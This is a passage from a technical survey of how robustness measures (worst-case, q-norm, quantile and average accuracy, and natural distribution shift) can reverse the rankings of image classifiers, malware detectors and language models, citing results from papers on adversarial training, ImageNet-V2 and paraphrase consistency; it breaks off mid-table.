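The mean also gives all eight attacks equal weight, as if they were equally common. If an attacker could choose among them for each picture, a model's accuracy would be at most the figure in the last column, and ConvNeXt-V2-large would lose its lead.

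Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *TaFD* proposed another defence against mixed attacks. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, one trained for L1 robustness and one for all three norms. The first labels 87.1% of unmodified pictures correctly and the second 81.7%, which suggests that training for broader robustness lowers accuracy on unmodified pictures, though the models' training methods also differ in other ways.

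### Malware detectors

A norm ball is close to meaningless for malware, because the altered file must still run. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, the byte 116 means "jump if equal" and 117 means "jump if not equal", so the smallest possible change to one byte can reverse a program's logic or break it. Yet an attacker can add thousands of unused bytes without changing what the program does.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested 37 versions of a detector with three stages. The first stage looks for byte patterns, called signatures, from known malware. In the second, a model inspects the file without running it. In the third, the file runs in an emulator, which is slow, and another model examines a record of what it does. The standard version emulates every file that the first two stages have not flagged. The other 36 save time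 by clearing files without emulation if the second-stage model scores them as very likely harmless, and some also use less training data. Ponte and colleagues set each version to flag about 1% of harmless programs.

They then simulated four attackers by altering 700 malware files in ways that kept the malware working. The first attacker knew nothing about the detector's internals and practised on a substitute model. The second knew the signatures, the third knew the second-stage model, and the fourth knew both. An attack on a file counted as a success if any of the attacker's methods got the file past the detector.

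Ponte and colleagues thought that, without attackers, the best balance of detection and speed came from a version with heavy filtering and the least training data for its third stage. It caught about 96% of malware. The standard version took at least four seconds per file, roughly ten times as long as most others. Under attack, the standard version was the most robust, although it only tied for first against the attacker who knew just the second-stage model. The family of versions that included the one they had preferred without attackers was the least robust. In those versions, a file that the second-stage model classifies as harmless never reaches the emulator, and the preferred version's third stage stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it.

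The ranking thus changed most when an attacker was introduced. The attacker's knowledge affected how the detector worked more than it affected the ranking. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. None of the attackers tried to fool the third stage directly, so Ponte and colleagues describe their robustness figures as upper bounds. An attack on that stage might hurt the standard version most, since it relies on the emulator more than the other versions do.

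### Are small-norm attackers realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the usual image tests have little to do with security. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a norm limit. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change too small for anyone to notice, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The norms used are also a poor guide to what people notice, since shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but usually makes a large change in any of them.

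Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks, which limit how much each pixel can change. Nobody had broken the classifier within that limit. Changing only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%, though the digits stayed legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle usually caused a misclassification within about six tries.

An attacker may not need to alter the inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unmodified inputs. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, L∞ training raised that rate from 4.3% to 8.0%, so the attacker would need about 12 pictures on average instead of 23.

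Defenders of norm balls reply that the balls provide a minimum test with exact rules. Nobody has to judge whether each slightly altered picture still shows a cat, and researchers can compare defences on identical terms. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, had helped introduce the norm-ball test as a toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The paper acknowledges that clear rules encouraged research, but says the best solutions mostly optimised the measure itself and did not seem to carry over.

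Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails the L∞ test will almost certainly fail under realistic threats. Kaufmann and colleagues' results fit this argument only if attackers can choose their method. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under both the L∞ and JPEG attacks, but under warping it scores 39.1%, against 11.8% for the L∞-trained ResNet-50. A buyer worried only about warping would therefore be wrong to reject ConvNeXt-V2-large for failing the L∞ test.

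Goodfellow also disagrees with part of the paper's argument about ordinary errors. He thinks that how easily attackers can find and repeat an error matters too, and that developers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect attacks. In Tramèr and Boneh's results, L∞ training lowers accuracy on unmodified pictures by 3.7 points and raises it on pictures under L∞ attack by 71.0 points, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about 5% of incoming pictures are L∞ attacks. If the attackers use L1 changes instead, the gain is only 16.4 points and the threshold rises to about 18%.

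## Image classifiers ranked under random, intermediate and worst-case changes

Even with a fixed set of perturbations, an evaluator can reverse a ranking of classifiers by giving more or less weight to the rare, damaging ones. Rice and colleagues proposed a scale from the average to the worst case, which evaluators can use to see where the order changes.

### The q-norm

For each picture, the evaluator considers random changes *δ* from a stated distribution *μ*, raises the loss under each change to the power *q*, takes the mean, and then takes the *q*-th root:

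$$\|\ell\|_{\mu,q}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

The model's score is the mean of this quantity over the test pictures. At *q* = 1, the score is the average-case loss. As *q* grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum counts. This *q* is unrelated to the norms that measure the size of a change, and the scale works with any perturbation set.

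Suppose that a classifier's loss on one picture is 0.01 for 99.9% of the allowed changes and 10 for the other 0.1%.

| *q* | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

At *q* = 10, the rare changes contribute 0.001 × 10¹⁰, or ten million, and the rest contribute almost nothing. The score is the tenth root of ten million, which is about 5.0. More generally, a region with probability *p* and a high loss *M* gives a score of about *M* × *p*^(1/*q*), so *q* controls how much rarity lowers the score. If the high-loss region had a probability of one in a billion, the score would be 1.3 at *q* = 10 and 8.1 at *q* = 100.

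A second classifier with a loss of 0.5 under every change would look 25 times worse than the first at *q* = 1 and almost 19 times better at *q* = 100. The two would tie at about *q* = 2.3.

### Estimating the score

Applying the formula to randomly drawn changes estimates the score well for small *q* but underestimates it for large *q*, where the score depends on changes that random draws seldom hit. In the example, all 500 draws would miss the bad region about 61% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.01 at every *q*. If the region contained only one in a million changes, they would all miss it 99.95% of the time, although the true score at *q* = 100 would be 8.7.

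Rice and colleagues use path sampling, which moves gradually from ordinary random changes towards damaging ones. An exponent *t* rises from 0 to *q* in equal steps. At each step, the program draws a change with probability proportional to *μ*(*δ*) × *ℓ*^*t*, so high-loss changes become more likely as *t* rises. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses from these changes.

The geometric mean comes from a short calculation. Let *z*(*t*) be the mean of *ℓ*^*t* over ordinary random changes. The derivative of log *z*(*t*) is the mean of log *ℓ* over changes drawn at exponent *t*. Since *z*(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to *q* gives log *z*(*q*), and dividing by *q* gives the logarithm of the *q*-norm:

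$$\log\|\ell\|_{\mu,q}=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p(\delta\mid t)}\big[\log \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]\,dt$$

In the two-region example, the chance of drawing a bad change is 0.1% at *t* = 0, 50% at *t* = 1 and 99.9% at *t* = 2. With *q* = 10, about a tenth of the draws therefore have a loss of 0.01 and the rest have a loss of 10. The geometric mean of one 0.01 and nine 10s is 5.0, which matches the table.

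Drawing changes from these lopsided distributions is difficult, so Rice and colleagues use a random walk that follows the gradient of the loss and bounces off the edges of the perturbation set. A defence that hides its gradients could presumably send this walk in the wrong direction, as it does with PGD. Rotations and crops have no usable gradient, so for these they use a random walk without one.

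### The reversal on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers under changes of up to 0.03 to each colour value. One was trained normally, one on randomly changed pictures, and one adversarially. The table shows their path-sampling estimates, except in the last column, which shows the highest loss that PGD found. Lower values are better.

| Training | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 | *q* = 1,000 | Worst found |
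|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Ordinary training does better than adversarial training in the average case but worse from *q* = 10 onwards. Training on random changes does better than adversarial training for longer, but is also worse by *q* = 100. The adversarially trained model's loss is fairly high throughout and barely rises as *q* increases and the measure gets stricter.

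The estimator also affects the ranking. With plain sampling, the model trained on random changes comes first at every *q* tested, even at 1,000, where it scores 0.756 against 0.761 for adversarial training. Someone using this simpler estimator would have concluded that random training was better across the whole scale.

A rough calculation shows why even *q* = 1,000 is far from the worst case for the ordinary model. If a very high loss required all 3,072 colour values to move in particular directions, a random change would move them all in those directions about once in 10⁹²⁵ draws. At *q* = 1,000, that loss would contribute only about 12% of its size to the score.

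The ranking of ordinary and adversarial training does not reverse on every dataset. On MNIST, adversarial training had a slightly lower loss even at *q* = 1 (0.039, against 0.043 for ordinary training).

### Robustness to all but a stated fraction of changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that *q* is hard to interpret. A user can't tell from a good score at *q* = 100 what the model can withstand. Training with the *q*-norm also takes a lot of computation. Rice and colleagues trained with it on MNIST but found CIFAR-10 much harder.

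Robey and colleagues ask instead whether a model is right under all but a fraction *ρ* of random changes. Their measure, quantile accuracy, is the share of pictures that pass:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho\;\Big]$$

With *ρ* = 1%, a picture counts as robust if the model labels at least 99% of its changed versions correctly. The matching measure for losses is the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction *ρ* of changes. That level is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues instead train on the mean loss over the worst fraction *ρ* of changes, which is never below that level. Financial analysts call this mean the conditional value-at-risk.

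The two-region example shows that the quantile can miss a small region of high loss. At *ρ* = 1% the quantile loss is only 0.01, because the bad region covers 0.1% of changes and the quantile excludes the worst 1%. At *ρ* = 0.05% the quantile loss rises to 10. The training objective includes the bad region even at *ρ* = 1%, because it averages the loss over the worst 1% of changes, which gives about 1.0.

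Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The reversal also appears in their results, which measure accuracy as the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The loss figures might have reflected only differences in confidence.

| Training | Unmodified | Random changes, mean | *ρ* = 5% | *ρ* = 1% | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
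| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Quantile-targeted | 93.82 | 93.77 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The model with ordinary training scores higher than the adversarially trained one when *ρ*, the share of random changes a model is allowed to fail, is 5%, but lower when *ρ* is 1%. The quantile-targeted model beats both under random changes at every *ρ*, but comes last under attack. On at least 87.8% of the test pictures, this model must therefore withstand 99% of random changes yet fail on one that PGD finds.

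### Which pictures belong in the denominator

A larger comparison seemed to contradict these results. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually beats quantile-targeted training even under random changes. They cautiously suggested that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

Much of the disagreement comes from which pictures are counted. *PRBench* measures robustness to random changes only on pictures that the model labelled correctly before any change. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for one type of network at *ρ* = 1%, with changes of up to 0.03. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all test pictures that the model labels correctly both before the change and under at least 99% of changes.

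| Training | Unmodified accuracy | Robust, of pictures first labelled correctly | Robust, of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Random changes | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Quantile-targeted | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training falls from first place to last. Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave misclassified pictures out of their denominator, arguing that a model that is consistently wrong about a picture is not robust on it. They consider it an inconsistency that Robey and colleagues' code includes such pictures. But Robey and colleagues' formula gives credit only for the true label, so a consistent mistake already counts as a failure. The *PRBench* figure is useful to someone who knows that the model classified the original picture correctly. A buyer choosing between models usually needs the share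 of all pictures.

Adversarial training does better under larger random changes. The same multiplication, applied to average accuracy, gives 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for adversarial training at a limit of 0.03, but 72.3% and 82.1% at 0.08. So the size of the noise can reverse the ranking even when the evaluator looks only at the average.

The newest training method also improves accuracy under random changes but reduces it under worst-case ones, compared with conventional adversarial training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains on randomly sampled damaging changes and gives less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, its model and a conventional adversarially trained one both label about 82% of unmodified pictures correctly. Its model scores 80.62% under the largest random changes tested, against 77.03% for the conventional one,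 but only 32.53% against 45.80% under PGD, an attack that searches for worst-case changes.

### From noise errors to nearby errors

A model can pass nearly every random test and fail almost every attack because of the geometry of images with thousands of pixel values. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) derive this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* for a classifier with a flat decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

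Suppose that a correctly labelled picture lies at straight-line distance *d* from the boundary. The evaluator adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. In any fixed direction, that part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, however many values the picture has. The model errs when it exceeds *d*, so the error rate *μ* (here a probability) is

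$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.1 on a 0–1 scale and 1% errors, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The whole noise vector is much longer. Its typical length is *σ* times the square root of the number of values, which for 3,072 values is 0.1 × 55.4, or 5.5. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy picture. In three dimensions the typical length would be only 0.17, and there would be no such gap.

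Even a large cut in the error rate moves the boundary only a little farther away. For the boundary to be more than 0.5 away, the usual L2 limit, the model could make no more than about one error in 3.5 million noisy versions. At one error in a billion, the boundary would still be only 0.60 away.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several real networks. For each picture, they measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained model departed from it most, with boundaries further away than the formula predicted.

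In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the PGD attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. Even a good prediction for one wrong class can therefore overstate the distance to the nearest error.

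If the starting point is a noisy picture, a theorem about normal distributions gives a distance bound that doesn't assume a flat boundary. For any error region with probability *μ* (up to one half), at least half of the noisy versions lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as any shape can at the same error rate.

Ford and colleagues conclude that research on noise and research on attacks address essentially the same problem, and that a model that makes errors in noise is already insecure. This is compatible with the reversals above, because adversarial training moves the boundary away from the pictures the model classifies correctly, which helps under larger noise, but also reduces how many it classifies correctly. Robustness to attacks is less closely connected to robustness to other kinds of change. Under a severe loss of contrast, the adversarially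 trained model scored 55% and the ordinary one 86%.

Robey and colleagues prove that, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a fixed fraction of changes shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by requiring full robustness does not. They present this as an advantage of their approach, but it also means that the requirement becomes very mild. If changes are spread evenly through an L2 ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 picture, a classifier with a flat boundary only 0.021 from the picture withstands 99% of them. Withstanding all but one in a billion would take a distance of about 0.054. An attacker with the same limit can move the picture the full 0.5 towards the boundary.

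### Choosing a measure

When nobody is searching for failures, the choice of measure depends on the harm a failure does. If the harms add up, as when each misread parcel label means one redelivery, the average error rate is the right measure because it gives the expected harm per picture. A higher *q* or a stricter quantile makes sense when even one failure is intolerable, or when the user needs to know which inputs are fragile.

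In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) recommend average-case robustness for debugging and worst-case tests for security. Worst-case tests count a picture as a failure whether the model gets it wrong under 1% of small changes or 99%, but a developer would want to look at the 99% picture first. Han and colleagues found that sampling needed about 10,000 random changes per picture to give a stable error rate, so they estimate the rate from linear approximations to the model's decision boundaries instead.

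A user who prefers a quantile can set *ρ* based on the number of exposures. A picture that barely passes at *ρ* = 1% would fail about ten times in 1,000 independent noisy frames. To keep the chance of any failure in those 1,000 frames below 1%, *ρ* would have to be about one in 100,000. Confirming that by sampling would take about 300,000 error-free draws per picture.

There is no similar rule for choosing *q*, which is probably more useful as a diagnostic. If the same model ranks first at every *q*, the user does not have to choose one value. If the ranking changes, the *q* at which it does so shows how much the decision depends on rare changes.

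An attacker who can adapt undermines all of these choices. Both *ρ* and *q* give rare failures less weight, but rarity protects a system only against attackers who choose changes at random, and even they need only about 100 tries on average to hit a region that covers 1% of changes. An attacker with gradients can go almost directly to that region, which is how PGD cut the quantile-targeted model's accuracy from 88.55% to 0.71%. If the threat model includes adaptive attackers, the evaluator has to estimate the maximum loss.

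Robey and colleagues reply that worst-case training greatly reduces a model's ordinary accuracy to protect against rare events. In their CIFAR-10 results, it lowers accuracy on unmodified pictures by ten percentage points. That is a good reason to avoid adversarial training for a system that faces only sensor noise, but it does not make a quantile score evidence of security.

### Average and worst wording of a prompt

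The same distinction arises for language models even when nobody is attacking them. People word the same question in many ways, and a model may answer some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. An evaluator can report the average accuracy over all wordings or count a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly.

Rewording test questions often changes average accuracy only a little. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that rewording the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma3-12B from 82.45% to 81.99% or 81.37%, depending on the rewording method. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found larger drops, of 6 to 10 points, for two small models on school science questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which covers nearly 54,000 benchmark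 questions, scores fell but the ranking of models changed little.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at individual questions. They had GPT-4.1-Mini reword each one, discarded rewordings that were too close to the original or seemed to change its meaning, and tested 13 models with random sampling switched off. The table shows one pair of models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and one pair on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

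| Test and model | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B with reasoning | 72.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-Mini | 15.2% | 8.4% | 22.5% |

In both pairs, the model with the better average does worse when every wording has to succeed. Neither reversal is well established, because the gaps are within sampling error and the scores in each pair do not cover exactly the same questions (405 and 262 for the TruthfulQA pair). The drop within each row is much clearer. For example, GPT-4.1 scores 15 points lower on TruthfulQA under the strict count than on average.

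Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual results change. Qwen-3 1.7B without reasoning answered 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, and the same share when Faghih and colleagues used its most common result for each question across wordings. But about 6% of all questions went from right to not right, and about 6% went the other way. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, were generally more consistent. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

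Developers can train language models against wordings that produce poor answers, much as they use adversarial training against harmful pixel changes in images. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that for Llama-2-13b-chat, an older model from Meta, responses to the best wording of a request could score twice as high for quality as responses to the worst. Training on simulated worst wordings improved worst-case results by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

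The average is the relevant figure for a person who asks once, if the rewordings resemble what people type. A company that must give every customer the same answer about a refund has more reason to use the strict count. Like robust accuracy under attack, the strict count is only an upper bound, because it covers only the rewordings somebody generated.

The strict count is also more sensitive to mistakes in the test itself, because one faulty rewording can fail a whole question but shifts an average only slightly. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample of Faghih and colleagues' rewordings asked exactly the same thing as the original. If each question had ten rewordings and 2% of all rewordings were faulty, about 18% of questions would include at least one faulty version. If 8% were faulty, about 57% would. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking with several judges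 raised the agreement and left their conclusions unchanged.

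## ImageNet classifiers on newly collected photographs

A classifier can lose accuracy even when nobody alters its inputs. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on one fixed set of ImageNet test photographs and treated the scores as estimates of their accuracy on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked these estimates in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set in the same way as the first.

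### Rebuilding the test

ImageNet's makers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures of each of 1,000 classes, then paid online workers to confirm which ones showed the class. Recht and colleagues repeated the process with pictures uploaded in a similar period. Workers saw grids of 48 pictures, including some from the original test, and picked those that belonged to the class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched the distribution in the original test, and removed mislabeled pictures by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 photographs.

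Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues equated to about five years of progress. The models' ranking barely changed, as these five examples show.

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
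| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results closely:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2$$

Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. If years of tuning models against the same test pictures had led to overfitting, as many people suspected, the newest models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concede that this result does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

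They thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. To see how much the selection rule mattered, they built two more tests from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy had been 11.8 points below the original on the matched test. It was only 3.2 points below when they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above when they used the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class. The choice of rule therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, although all three tests had correct labels and an average selection frequency above 0.7.

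### Noise in the selection frequencies

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would pick a picture, and matching on rough estimates introduces a bias.

They compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These match the rigged coins on those ten flips, but will average five heads on the next ten. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained more hard-to-recognise pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered it. A Flickr picture that nine of ten workers picked was therefore more likely to have got that score by luck than an ImageNet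 picture with the same score.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution in the pool and a Beta(*α* + 1, *β*) distribution, which leans higher, in the original test. If *n* workers see each picture, the matched test has the distribution

$$p_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

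With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, the new test is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the pool's share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture in both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the originals and 73% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues had screened their workers more strictly, which may explain why both figures rose. But they also found the bias in Recht and colleagues' data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

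They then estimated how models would have done if the new pictures had been as recognisable as the old ones. Reweighting by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because those frequencies are still noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which cut the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer models therefore no longer had a clear extra advantage on the new pictures, though there was still no clear sign of overfitting.

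The 11.7 figure is the drop in accuracy on the photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, while the 3.6 figure estimates the drop on new photographs that are as easy to recognise as the originals. The larger drop still matters. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original and new photographs, so the new ones seem to be harder mainly for models.

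### Effective robustness

Original accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 so well that a high score there may only mean that a model is good at ImageNet. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate the two. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions and defined effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that a fitted curve predicts from the original test:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

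The curve *β* was fitted to 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero.

Their example compares two imaginary models, called A and B here. Taori and colleagues fit their curve on a transformed scale, but Recht and colleagues' straight line is enough to show the calculation.

| Model | Original | Shifted | Predicted | Effective robustness |
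|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 |

B is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but A has much higher effective robustness. Someone who needs to label shifted pictures should use B. A researcher would be more interested in how A was trained, because the same method might help a more accurate model.

A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse on the original test, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a robustness method is applied to a model. On one set of video frames, where a model had to label every frame in a short stretch correctly, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, which means that on average they were less accurate on the shifted data than the ordinary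 models they came from.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing pictures, for example with noise, blur, simulated fog or a PGD attack. A natural shift uses unmodified pictures, such as those in ImageNet-V2, video frames, or photographs of objects in varied scenes. Synthetic tests take little effort to create and are easy to control, so researchers would like to substitute them for natural ones.

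Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Among models with some robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For PGD attacks the correlation was −0.05. Recht and colleagues had seen a similar result on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where the standard adversarially trained model fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models, so being harder to attack gave it no advantage on new pictures.

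Training on more data helped most, but not reliably. One model trained with 300 million extra pictures had a drop of 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 where the curve predicted 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection did slightly worse than predicted. (Later models trained on web data, such as CLIP, did much better on several natural shifts.)

The photographs in a natural test can still be selected in an artificial way. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and it was hard mainly for models no better than that one. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so later models quickly narrowed the gap between the two.

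In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found that training on synthetically altered pictures did help with some natural shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They also tested two ways of altering training pictures: AugMix, which combines simple edits, and DeepAugment, which passes each picture through an image-processing network that has been deliberately perturbed.

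| Model | Original photographs, same classes | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, ten times more labelled data | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |

The two augmentations together added 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Ten times more labelled data added only 1.1 points. Adversarial training has the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy in both columns, so the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness.

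Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped against synthetic corruptions also helped on these. But augmentation did little on photographs of shop fronts. A model trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on North American shop fronts and 56.7% on French ones, and the best augmentation lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%. On clothing photographs with changes in viewpoint, zoom and size, no method helped much beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

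These results refute the general claim that synthetic robustness does not transfer, but they are compatible with Taori and colleagues' narrower finding that it often does not. Taori and colleagues also measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the two augmentations on ImageNet-R. Altering textures in training seems to help when the new pictures differ in texture or sharpness, but there is little reason to expect it to help when they differ by showing French architecture.

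### When better original scores mean worse shifted scores

Effective robustness is easiest to interpret when models that do better on the original test also do better on the shifted one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that models that do better on the original test can do worse on the shifted one. One of the paper's datasets is Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images and the shifted test images come from a different hospital.

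They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the original hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added versions trained to rely on different features. It also appeared to some extent in four of five other datasets.

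This can happen when relying on a feature raises accuracy on the original data but lowers it on the shifted data. If cows usually stand on grass in the original images and on sand in the shifted ones, a model that relies more on grass to recognize cows will do better on the original images and worse on the shifted ones.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons missed such cases because of how researchers chose their models. When Teney's team kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relationship disappeared. Researchers who keep only the models with the best original accuracy can't discover that a discarded model did better on the shifted data. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common these reversals are, and they treat ImageNet-V2 as a small shift on which original accuracy remains a good guide.

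### How strong the shift is

The ranking can also change with the strength of a single kind of shift. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added random noise to handwritten digits at ten levels of strength. They trained small networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help with unfamiliar data. For each method, the table gives the average accuracy of the three models that did best at level 4.

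| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
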